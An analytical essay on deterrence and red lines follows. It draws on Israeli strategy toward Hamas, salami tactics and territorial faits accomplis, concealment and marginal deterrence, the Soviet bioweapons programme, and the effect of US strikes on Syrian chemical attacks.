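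Critics in Israel and abroad said well before 2023 that the doctrine was no substitute for a political strategy. Molad, an Israeli think tank, argued that governments had given the army the impossible task of intimidating Israel's neighbours into accepting the situation created by the 1967 war, and that the doctrine rested on mistaken assumptions about what motivated the other side. The International Crisis Group's *From Gaza to peace with Palestinians, Israel has no long-term strategy* (2021) made a similar complaint. People who see themselves as resisting an occupation may also become more determined each time they are attacked.

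### After October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza then killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. The debate had mostly been about how long the quiet lasts, but it now also had to cover what an opponent prepares during that time.

In *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023* (2025), an article from the Israeli security research institute INSS, Elli Lieberman blames cumulative deterrence itself. Israel carried out large operations against Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021, but each brought only temporary quiet, and rockets were flying again two months after the 2021 operation. Lieberman argues that Israel was in an "attrition trap" because Hamas wanted a long war that would wear Israel down, and limited rounds of fighting gave it one. Hamas could present its losses as setbacks on the way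 to victory, while civilian deaths in Gaza turned foreign opinion against Israel.

Lieberman also thinks good defences made things worse. Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, intercepted about 90% of the rockets aimed at protected areas in 2021. Because few Israelis died, their governments could tolerate another round every few years and avoid a costly ground war. Meanwhile Hamas extended its tunnels, trained a commando force and moved to a more offensive doctrine, so rocket fire was a poor measure of the threat.

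According to Lieberman, Hamas expected its attack to bring another limited campaign and then a ceasefire. Repeated punishment may have encouraged this mistake by making the penalty predictable. An actor that has learned to expect a penalty of 40 may well plan a violation worth 100. Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas official, later said Hamas would not have attacked if it had known what would follow.

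Lieberman's alternative is to defeat the opponent on the ground and then withdraw before the opponent can start a war of liberation. His example is Israel's conflict with Egypt. Israeli raids in 1955, including a humiliating one on Gaza, did not stop infiltration from Egypt, because President Nasser thought Israel was bluffing. The war of 1956 changed his mind, and deterrence then held for eleven years. When Nasser tested it in 1960, Israel only had to mobilise troops to deter him. Israel's victory in 1967 was much bigger but deterred Egypt for only a few months, which Lieberman attributes to Israel's decision to keep the land it had captured.

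His other main example is the 2006 war against Hezbollah, which he credits with 17 years of deterrence on the Lebanese border. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he wouldn't have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers that started the war if he had known how Israel would respond.

These cases are suggestive, but they are few and each has other possible explanations. After 1956, UN peacekeepers stood between the Egyptian and Israeli armies until Nasser expelled them in May 1967, shortly before the next war. Lieberman writes that Israel used no ground troops in the 2014 operation, but the BESA Center described a land incursion that summer. Israel had therefore tried ground operations in Gaza at least twice before 2023. Lieberman could reply that they were too limited to defeat Hamas, but then it is hard to say in advance how large an operation has to be.

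Lieberman's successful cases also look like long lulls. The peace with Egypt broke down in 1967, and the quiet on the Lebanese border ended in October 2023, when Hezbollah began firing in support of Hamas. He predicts that the Gaza war will finally deter Hamas, but only if Israel maintains that deterrence properly.

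## The view that violations continue in smaller or hidden forms

On this view, an actor that has been punished once takes the enforcer seriously and switches to violations that are smaller, of another kind or better hidden. The punishment helps it choose them by showing which acts bring a response and often how the enforcer detected those acts. The arguments come from strategists who study how states take each other's territory and economists who study law enforcement.

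### Staying below the line

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the name of the best-known method at least as far back as Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian communist leader of the late 1940s. Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of their own party, slice by slice.

Schelling described how the same method works between states. The intruder starts with an act small enough to disown, such as stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If the other side objects, the intruder can call it a mistake and lose very little. Otherwise the act becomes a precedent for going further. Maass adds that the tactic appeals most when retaliation would be damaging, when the other side probably won't reverse the gain, and when the intruder can calm fears about what it will take next.

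Salami tactics can also go wrong. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience had a limit. Many small violations also give the enforcer many chances to catch one. The economist George Stigler made this point about ordinary criminals in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970 (Stigler, 1974). If the police have a 20% chance of solving any one theft, they have an 89% chance of solving at least one of ten. Stigler concluded that thieves have a strong incentive to commit a few large thefts instead of many small ones. Committing many small violations therefore makes sense only if the penalty for being caught once is small.

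Much of the evidence on small violations between states comes from the political scientist Dan Altman, who studies faits accomplis. A fait accompli is a gain that one side simply takes, leaving the other to accept it or fight to reverse it. *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (The National Interest, 2018) reports that Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. His doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015), found that two-thirds of such land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, meaning an island in an awkward position between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. States gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening the owner into giving it up. Altman used declassified documents on the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis to argue that states in a crisis look for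 gaps in each other's red lines and take what they can without openly firing on the other side.

Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* argues that conquerors used to start a war and then occupy large areas, but since 1945 they have more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war (summarised in Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman concluded that a state can credibly deter a large attack and still fail to deter a small seizure.

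This pattern looks like displacement, but it doesn't show that enforcement caused it. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that many small seizures mostly can't be explained by the land's material or ethnic value, and that these often result from officers trying to advance their careers by being seen to take territory. Such officers might seize land regardless of what happened to earlier offenders. Disputed land is also often ambiguous to begin with, so some of the two-thirds would probably have been grey areas even if nobody had chosen them for that reason. Most of Altman's cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, as War on the Rocks notes, so they are a doubtful guide to how a government will treat weapons it thinks it needs to survive.

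### Switching to a substitute

An actor can also pursue the same aim by a different method. In 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against American wishes and announced that they would treat any effort to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman sent no troops against them. According to Schelling, he told General de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling wrote that landlords do the same when they turn off a tenant's water and electricity instead of dragging the family out.

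The most useful substitutes for a banned weapon have lawful uses. The usual example is the chlorine attacks in Syria. A government can't plausibly explain a stock of sarin, but it can own chlorine to treat drinking water, so the enforcer has to prove that someone used the chlorine as a weapon.

Suppose that in the running example, the prohibited act is worth 10 to the actor and the substitute is worth 6. After one punishment, the expected penalty for a violation that the enforcer always recognises is 16.4. If the enforcer recognises use of the substitute as a violation only 30% of the time, the expected penalty for using it is 4.9, so the actor gains 1.1 on average. The prohibition still has some effect, since the actor settles for something it values less. But whether the victims are better off depends on how much harm the substitute does, which may have little to do with its value to the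 actor.

Moving the line may not solve this problem. A government trying to keep another state from getting nuclear weapons could forbid it to enrich uranium, build a weapon or test one. Altman and Miller argue that each of these lines has weaknesses that let the state advance its programme while limiting the response. A nuclear test is hard to deny, but a state that stops just short of one may have everything else ready. A ban on enrichment applies much earlier, when the state can still say it is making reactor fuel.

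### Paying to hide

The actor may also commit the same violation in secret. After one punishment, this is worthwhile if hiding cuts the chance of detection below about 0.61 (10 divided by 16.4).

However, Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, points out that evading a prohibition always has a cost, part of which is the productive opportunities that people give up. Suppose the actor can spend 5 to reduce the chance of detection from 1 to 0.2. Its average net gain is then as follows.

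| | Violate openly | Violate in secret | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any punishment | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| After one punishment | −6.4 | 1.7 | 0 |

Before the punishment, the actor violates the prohibition openly because hiding isn't worth the effort. Afterwards, it violates the prohibition in secret. If it does so as often as before, the enforcer will see 80% fewer violations and may well conclude that the punishment worked.

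The punishment raises the value an actor must place on the violation to go ahead from 5.8 to 8.3, so it deters those in between. Secrecy also limits what a violator can do with the result, since a weapon that nobody knows about can't frighten anyone. And Stigler expected the chance of detection to rise after each arrest, because the police learn the offender's habits.

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that when offenders can spend resources on reducing their chance of getting caught, the highest possible fine is not always best, partly because a higher fine gives them a reason to spend more on concealment. In Becker's simple formula, by contrast, a harsher penalty looks like a cheaper response to concealment than hiring more inspectors.

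Suppose the actor could also pay 8 for a much better hiding place, where the chance of detection is only 0.03. With a penalty of 40, it prefers the cheaper hiding place, which leaves it with 1.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for the better one. If the penalty doubles to 80, the cheaper hiding place loses it 1.6, while the better one still leaves it with 1.0. The actor therefore continues to violate and becomes much harder to find. Reducing the value of hiding places, for example by rewarding informants, would work better here than raising the penalty.

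Commonly cited examples of activity that continued in secret after enforcement include Iraq's nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 and the smuggling of AI chips past American export controls.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how large a violation outsiders can miss when a ban has no inspectors. No enforcement preceded the programme, so it isn't evidence that punishment drives violators into hiding.

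The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft provided for on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed it when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971.

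The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were on standby for a major war. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of the order. Much of the work took place under civilian cover, in institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

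The ban did not stop the Soviet program, but it did make it more secret. The National Defense University's *Soviet Biological Weapons Program* explains that the Soviets classified the program more highly than their nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. The motives for expanding it had little to do with fear of punishment. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet molecular biology, which lagged far behind the West, and reportedly said that the Party would fund one weapon sooner than ten drugs. Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had really stopped their own program.

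In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that American analysts soon suspected an airborne leak, while the Soviets blamed tainted meat and kept investigators away. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, found the Soviet account plausible and told the Senate so in 1989. Other scientists noted that even a proven leak might not prove a violation, because the Biological Weapons Convention allowed defensive research.

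Meselson could not visit until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. Dozens of people had died, and it took fifteen years to settle publicly what had happened.

After the accident, the Soviets stopped producing anthrax in Sverdlovsk and set up a new facility at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, where they made a strain three times as lethal. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin said he had believed this was done until he learned that the laboratories had moved. This was a kind of displacement, but an accident caused it and no penalty was involved.

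The West learned the programme's true size from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

Even this did not end the violation. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Leitenberg found that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to open its military facilities to visits. Talks about the visits dragged on until 1996 and then stopped, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. By then the violator expected no serious consequences, which was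 the problem Ikle had warned about.

### Why an enforcer might tolerate small violations

Smaller violations can follow a punishment even when the enforcer was not too lenient. Stigler's essay gives the strongest argument for this. With enough police, he wrote, a society could identify almost every speeding driver, but it has other uses for the money and must settle for the amount of compliance it can afford. It should then give offenders who will break the law anyway a reason not to do something worse.

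Stigler called this marginal deterrence. If a court executes people for minor assault as well as murder, someone who has committed an assault has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Penalties and the chance of detection should therefore rise with the seriousness of the offence. The idea is much older than the term, and Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More* credits the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria with an eighteenth-century version.

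Suppose the actor in the running example can also commit a small violation, worth 3 to it, but only openly. The table shows the actor's average net gain after one punishment.

| | Every violation brings a penalty of 40 | The enforcer tolerates small violations |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 |
| Small violation | −13.4 | 3 |
| Large violation, open | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Large violation, hidden | 1.7 | 1.7 |

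The actor chooses the large hidden violation if the enforcer punishes all violations equally, but a small one if the enforcer tolerates small violations and nothing else changes. The enforcer can still impose some penalty on the small violation. A penalty of 2 would leave the actor with 2.2 on average, which is more than it gets from the hidden violation.

So a prohibition that people constantly violate in small ways may still prevent the violations that matter most. A government that responds to nerve gas with missiles and to lesser attacks with sanctions could be following Stigler's advice, whether or not it means to.

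However, tolerance only helps if the actor would otherwise do something worse. If the actor could not hide its violations, a penalty of 40 for every violation would make it comply, and tolerating small ones would only allow harm the enforcer could have prevented. Tolerance also fails if small violations add up to a large one, because the actor then commits a large violation without facing the large penalty. An enforcer can guard against this by counting violations together and raising the penalty as the total grows, but it needs good records and must be willing to respond to violations that look trivial on their own.

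Stigler also noticed that convicting innocent people weakens marginal deterrence, because it removes the assurance that complying is safe.

### Sharp lines and vague lines

A sharp line tells the actor exactly how far it can go. It therefore seems better to leave some doubt, as governments sometimes do deliberately. In 1958, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, depending on whether they saw it as part of an attack on Formosa (now Taiwan). Schelling thought that a country could also discourage small intrusions by gaining a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If it can't respond reliably to every intrusion, responding unpredictably to a few may still deter some of them.

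The booby traps needn't be common. In the example, the small violation is worth 3 to the actor, which expects to lose 16.4 from a response meant for large violations. It will therefore avoid the small violation if it sees more than an 18% chance that the enforcer will respond as if to a large one. But vagueness that deters the small violation also gives up some marginal deterrence, because the actor has no attractive small violation left and returns to the large hidden one, which still brings it 1.7.

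Vague lines also make it easier for the enforcer to back out, because nobody can prove that it broke a promise. This protects its reputation when it does nothing, but gives the actor less reason to expect a response. Altman's figures suggest that states notice such openings, since they often seize land whose status is unclear. A company also can't reliably comply with a regulation whose limits it has to guess, and a court may refuse to uphold a penalty for breaking it.

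A sharp line is easier to enforce consistently, but drawing one can distract from why the actor wants to cross it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian nuclear bomb focused too much on where to draw the red line, just as Cold War arms control debates had focused on weapons counts and loopholes and paid too little attention to Soviet goals.

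In slides for NSI, Altman warns that a clear public declaration is not a complete solution, and recommends tripwires, which are often the best defence against small seizures, according to the slides. A tripwire is a small force stationed where an intruder can't advance without attacking it, as Western troops were in West Berlin during the Cold War. This leaves the intruder no small step to take. Altman acknowledges that placing the troops can provoke the other side, and that American tripwires may not be worth their risks and costs.

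A duty to admit inspectors can serve the same purpose for a hidden programme. Refusing entry then becomes a violation, which is much easier to see than the work inside the building. The Biological Weapons Convention contained no such duty, so the Soviet Union could keep inspectors out of its laboratories without openly breaking the treaty.

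## The view that stakes and assurances decide

A violator may expect to be punished again and still go ahead because it needs what the violation brings. Researchers who start from this possibility think an enforcer's record matters much less than what each side has at stake now and whether the violator believes it will be safe if it complies.

### Power and interests

Daryl Press, one of the sceptics whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo set out to answer, argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that a country's credibility in a crisis depends on its power and interests, not on its past behaviour (quoted by his university, Dartmouth, 2014). In this theory, usually called "current calculus", leaders ask whether the other side could carry out its threat and whether the issue matters enough for it to do so. In the rival "past actions" theory, they look at whether the other side kept its word before.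 According to HuffPost, Press compared the two using official transcripts and declassified memos rather than public statements, which leaders often make to persuade people.

In the running example, one punishment raised the actor's belief that the enforcer is resolute from 0.05 to 0.34. If Press is right, the punishment would hardly change that belief. The actor would learn more from seeing the enforcer move bombers within range, or from realising that the banned weapon could reach the enforcer's own cities.

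One of his tests was the series of crises in the 1930s in which Britain and France gave way to Hitler. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. *American 'Credibility'*, in The National Interest, recounts that before Germany annexed Austria in 1938, its leaders were not relying on the Allies' failure to act when Hitler remilitarised the Rhineland. But the Allies kept backing down in the same years that Germany rearmed, so both theories predict that Allied threats would lose credibility. The test therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave each other.

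The crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962 distinguish better between the theories. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. If past actions determined credibility, this should have ruined it. *What causes credibility?*, Press's doctoral thesis, uses American and British archives to show that Soviet credibility instead grew over these years, as he expected from the balance of power and interests. In Kreps and Wilson's model, by contrast, a chain store that gives way once loses its reputation for good.

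Press also noticed that leaders worry constantly about how their own past conduct looks to an enemy but ignore the enemy's past conduct when they judge its threats. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* suggests that leaders may assume the other government is naturally more aggressive than their own.

Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), had already concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He compared deterrence theory with social psychology in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina. He argues from the finding that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. An adversary is pleased when a state retreats, he argues, so it puts the retreat down to circumstances, such as an unready army, and doesn't expect another.

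The violator doesn't want to be punished, so the same reasoning implies that it will attribute a punishment to the enforcer's character. A reputation for toughness would then be easier to gain than to lose, which is the opposite of what happened in the running example. But the violator might conclude that the enforcer is hostile and will attack no matter what the violator does.

Other researchers have since defended the idea that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that past conduct matters before a crisis starts, when leaders decide whether to challenge at all. Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve*, finds that individual leaders acquire reputations from what they say and do. Harvey and Mitton argue that reputations are sometimes worth fighting for, and apply this to how Syria, Iran and North Korea might see the United States.

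Press's argument may also fit red lines less well than the crises he studied. The American interest in Berlin was easy to see because American troops were there. It is much harder to tell how much a government cares about nerve gas in another country's civil war, and its response to the last attack may be the best evidence available. If so, violators have to infer current interests from past actions.

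### Who crosses the line

An actor that keeps violating a prohibition after several punishments doesn't necessarily show that punishment fails to deter. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains why. States choose whether to start a crisis. Those that expect strong resistance and have little to gain stay out, so they never appear in a list of crises. The states that do appear have usually already taken the likely resistance into account, and are harder to deter.

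The same reasoning applies to punishments. Suppose ten actors would gain 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 from a violation. They face one of two enforcers, one they believe is lax and one they believe is strict. Either enforcer punishes every violation, and all the actors then expect a penalty of 17 for the next one.

| | Lax enforcer | Strict enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty before any violation | 5 | 15 |
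| Actors that never violate | 2 | 7 |
| Actors that violate once | 8 | 3 |
| Violators that stop after the punishment | 6 | 1 |

The lax enforcer's punishments stop three-quarters of the violators, while the strict enforcer's stop only a third. The strict enforcer had prevented most violations before they happened, but someone who looked only at what happened after each punishment would think the lax one was better at deterrence. In both cases, the two actors with the most to gain continue, and another punishment that only confirms the penalty of 17 won't stop them.

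Fearon developed the argument to explain a dispute between two pairs of researchers. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state issued a warning to protect the threatened state. They found that the warning worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of these cases, accepted only ten as genuine, and found at most two successes. They had discarded cases in which the threats did not credibly show what the states intended. According to Fearon, this left them with the most determined challengers, whom warnings were least likely to deter.

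He illustrated this with Germany's decisions in two crises. In July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg seems to have thought Russia about as likely to fight as to stay out if Austria attacked Serbia. When Russia began to mobilise, he concluded that it would probably fight, but he had already accepted that risk. He thought British intervention less likely. A clear British warning on 29 July led him to cable Vienna twice to urge restraint, but the cables came too late to matter. In 1903, Germany used gunships to press Venezuela to pay its debts and did not expect the United States to object. Theodore Roosevelt gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still dispute whether Roosevelt was threatening war.

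Fearon claims that credible threats and failures tend to occur together across crises, not that the threats cause the failures. They occur together because determined challengers are the ones willing to defy a credible threat. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should still work better. The cases also concern warnings during a crisis, so they support the conclusion about repeated punishment only by analogy.

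The argument can also be too convenient for an enforcer, who can always claim that unseen actors stayed away. To check such a claim, researchers would need to find actors who could have violated the prohibition, had some reason to, and decided against it because of the likely penalty.

### When complying looks dangerous

So far, the running example has mostly assumed that an actor that complies is safe. If it isn't, the penalty deters only to the extent that violating makes punishment more likely. The actor then violates when

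**gain > (chance of punishment if it violates − chance if it complies) × penalty**

After one punishment, the chance of punishment for a violation was 0.41, and the expected penalty of 16.4 exceeded the gain of 10. If the actor also sees a 0.2 chance that the enforcer will attack it even if it complies, violating adds only 0.21 × 40 = 8.4 to its expected penalty. That is less than the gain, so it violates. Convincing the actor that it would not be attacked if it complied would deter it without making the punishment harsher or more likely.

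A punishment can therefore make a threat more credible without making violation less attractive. Before the punishment, violating added 5.8 to the actor's expected penalty. Suppose the punishment raises the perceived chance of punishment for violating to 0.41, but also convinces the actor that the enforcer wants to destroy it, so the actor puts the chance of an attack if it complies at 0.27. Violating now adds only 5.6, so the actor has slightly more reason to violate than before, even though it takes the enforcer much more seriously.

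Even a perfectly reliable promise from the enforcer may not be enough, because the actor may have other enemies and too much at stake against them to comply. A ruler who gives up a weapon during a civil war might never face an air strike and still lose his capital to the rebels.

### "Resolve plus bombs"

The most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to a real red line is *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (2025), by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf. They explain the success or failure of threats by three factors: credibility (whether the target believes the threat), the balance of motivations (which side cares more), and assurance.

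They criticise what they call the "resolve plus bombs" formula of talking tough and threatening some air strikes. Their earlier article, *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), found that this approach was not enough to change Syria's calculations about using chemical weapons in 2012 and 2013. In an interview for the Middlebury Institute, Knopf told Abukins that American governments practise deterrence this way almost unconsciously. In his view, the threat was never big enough compared with what was at stake for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting to survive while the United States was enforcing a norm.

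The American government also gave Assad little reason to think that complying would save him. President Obama had called for his removal, so Assad could expect the United States to keep trying to oust him even if he never used chemical weapons. Libya gave him another reason for doubt, because NATO had helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, after he gave up his weapons of mass destruction.

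*Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* argues, according to Quillen's (2026) review, that President Trump may have made the opposite mistake. His focus on the militant group Islamic State suggested to Assad that the United States was less of a threat than before. Too much assurance can therefore weaken a threat, while assurances can be hard to believe when the threat is too strong.

Credibility proved hard to judge. Knopf recalls that after the American missile strike of April 2017, some commentators said Trump had restored American credibility, while others called the strike a pinprick that couldn't possibly deter anyone. He thinks such actions are often inherently ambiguous. An enforcer therefore can't be sure the violator will see a strike as intended.

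### Why compellence did better

Strategists generally expect compellence to be harder than deterrence, partly because a leader who gives something up is visibly yielding to pressure. In Syria, however, threats did not keep Assad from using chemical weapons, but in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, he agreed to surrender his stockpile and join the treaty that bans them.

Moran, Bowen and Knopf attribute this to Russia's involvement. Once the United States began preparing to strike, Russia feared another Libya and the loss of its last real ally in the Middle East. It told Assad that it couldn't protect him from American intervention if he kept the weapons, but would back him if he gave them up. The American threat had become more credible, the balance of motivations had changed, and Assad now had an assurance from a government with its own reasons to keep him in power.

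Russia's backing also eased a problem Schelling identified, that assurances are harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. Obama could hardly promise to keep Assad in office, and Assad would have had little reason to believe him if he did. Russia could make that promise more convincingly.

But the agreement was only a partial success, because Syria secretly kept some nerve agents. Assad therefore gave up less than he appeared to, which may have made the deal easier to accept. The comparison between deterrence and compellence is also uneven, because the United States was visibly preparing to attack when it demanded the stockpile but not when it first drew the red line. Since all three factors changed within a few weeks, the outcome can't show how much each one mattered.

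The book advises threatening what the target cares about most. For Assad that was power, so threatening his rule might have deterred him better than threatening an air base. But such a threat had to come with a believable promise to leave him in power if he complied, and the United States had to be willing to carry out the threat. Obama did not want to intervene directly and feared that Islamic extremists would take Damascus if Assad fell.

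*A Realist Approach to Syria*, by Adam Lammon and Jacob Eishen, published in The National Interest after the strikes of April 2018, is more pessimistic. They argue that limited strikes can't deter a ruler who sees the forbidden act as essential to his survival, and that Russian soldiers stationed across Syria made it too risky to threaten more valuable targets. In their view, the quickest way to end chemical attacks was to end the war, which meant letting Assad feel secure enough not to need the weapons. This would have rewarded a ruler who had gassed civilians, though they would also have punished him through sanctions on senior officials.

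### Can three factors explain anything?

Chris Quillen, who has worked on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism in American intelligence for more than 30 years, calls the book an excellent contribution but doubts that it can predict much. His main objection is that, with three factors of varying strength, an analyst can pick whichever one fits the outcome. If a credible threat fails, the analyst can say that the target cared too much, had too little assurance, or had too much. The book sometimes seems to assume that if Assad used sarin, he must have felt threatened. Quillen points out that this doesn't help an official predict when the next attack will come.

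The end of Assad's rule makes the problem worse. If he used chemical weapons when he felt most threatened, he should have been most likely to use them in late 2024, as his opponents closed in on Damascus. He didn't use them, and Moran, Bowen and Knopf say in an epilogue that deterrence was probably not the reason, since the United States was making no such threats at the time. They think his government fell too quickly and his army was too weak for him to respond. Quillen isn't satisfied with this explanation and asks why Assad did not at least try.

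The epilogue's explanation is plausible, since a ruler may want to use a weapon but have no unit left that will fire it. But it adds a fourth factor, the ability to act, after the outcome was known. Another possible explanation is that a weapon is most useful to a ruler who is in danger but could still be saved. If Assad thought the war was lost, a chemical attack would have gained him little. This explanation also needs a way to tell beforehand when a ruler will think his position is hopeless.

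Researchers could reduce the risk of circular reasoning by measuring stakes without looking at the violations. For a civil war, they might record how close the front line was to the capital, or how many soldiers the government could still deploy, before comparing these measures with the dates of chemical attacks.

### What should happen if this view is right

On this view, violations should depend on how well the violator is doing. An actor that is losing a war may violate again a week after being punished, while one that is winning may stop for years without further enforcement. Knopf says that Syria kept using chemical weapons until Assad thought he had won. By contrast, if beliefs about the enforcer fade, the timing of the next violation should depend on how long ago the last punishment was.

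The same punishment should also stop an actor that wants a minor advantage but not one that fears for its survival, even if both believe the enforcer is resolute. An actor that has moved to smaller or better hidden violations should return to open, flagrant ones if it comes to need them, even if the enforcer is as willing to punish as before.

On this view, a believable promise of safety should reduce violations even if the enforcer makes punishment no harsher or more likely. A threat to overthrow the violator regardless of what it does should increase violations, however credible the threat is.

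## Did the strikes of 2017 and 2018 stop chemical attacks in Syria?

The United States threatened to strike the Syrian government in 2013, did so in 2017 and carried out a larger strike in 2018, each time after a deadly chemical attack. Several organisations recorded chemical attacks throughout the civil war, so the months before and after each event can be compared.

### The red line and the disarmament deal

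President Obama drew his red line on 20 August 2012. The first recorded chemical attack came four months later, in the city of Homs. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) lists 33 attacks before 21 August 2013, and the United States did not respond to any of them with force. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta and Moadamiya, outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,000 people.

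Obama prepared to strike, then held back on 9 September to try diplomacy. Five days later, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stocks to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

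Brookings argues that this episode deterred Assad even though the United States never fired a missile. For nearly two weeks, Assad and his Russian and Iranian backers did not know how devastating the response might be, when the rebels could still have overthrown him. He never repeated an attack on the scale of Ghouta. In the chain-store models, an enforcer that threatens and then gives way should lose its reputation, but Obama got something in return for holding back, so Assad could not simply conclude that American threats were empty.

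### Chlorine replaces sarin

The deal left Syria with its chlorine, which the Convention allows states to own for civilian use. The Syrian military could put it into bombs without specialised equipment. Chlorine is much less lethal than sarin. Schneider and Lütkefend report that during the war, medical workers and first responders in opposition areas counted 188 deaths directly caused by chlorine and treated more than 5,000 people injured by it. Most attacks killed few people or none, so they rarely made news abroad.

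The first chlorine attack on their list took place on 3 April 2014, less than seven months after the deal. Rebels in Hama province were then trying to cut the motorway between Damascus and Aleppo. Over three months, government helicopters dropped chlorine on towns along the road at least 43 times. UN and OPCW investigators later found that there had been at least 17 attacks in and around the small town of Kafr Zita.

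Chlorine bombs were too inaccurate to support troops. During a rebel offensive in Idlib province between March and June 2015, the government carried out 58 chlorine attacks while its front lines were collapsing, and only three hit contested areas. Many of the others hit towns that the government had no prospect of recapturing at the time. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the aim was to punish civilians until they fled or stopped supporting the rebels. Chlorine suited this aim because it is heavier than air and sinks into the basements where people shelter from ordinary bombs.

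The change from sarin to chlorine looks like displacement, but the deal may not have caused all of it. Schneider and Lütkefend could not identify the agent in 24 of the 37 pre-deal attacks they list, and some of these may have involved chlorine. The military also adapted its first chlorine bombs from the explosive barrel bombs that the air force had been dropping since August 2012, and it might have done so without the deal.

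The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014. From August 2015, a joint OPCW-UN team had a mandate to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, until a Russian veto ended its work in November 2017. Detection and attribution therefore improved, but punishment remained unlikely because nobody was willing to use force over chlorine.

### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

Sarin attacks also resumed after the deal. Schneider and Lütkefend list one poorly documented attack in February 2015 and then six in less than four months: three on 12 December 2016, two in the town of Latamenah in March 2017, and one in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Three days later, President Trump ordered the 59-missile strike on Shayrat air base.

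The government soon went back to using chlorine, most heavily in early 2018, when it set out to recapture Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held area next to Damascus. First responders there counted more than 23,000 projectiles of all kinds and 19 chlorine attacks. Few of the weapons were chemical, but survivors almost unanimously said that fear and rumours of imminent gas attacks were widespread, partly because people remembered the sarin attack of 2013.

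On 7 April 2018, two canisters of chlorine crashed into residential buildings in Douma, the last rebel-held town in the area, and at least 43 people died. A member of the town's negotiating committee said the attack put him and his colleagues under new pressure to surrender, because people feared another attack and saw no international deterrent. The town surrendered the next day.

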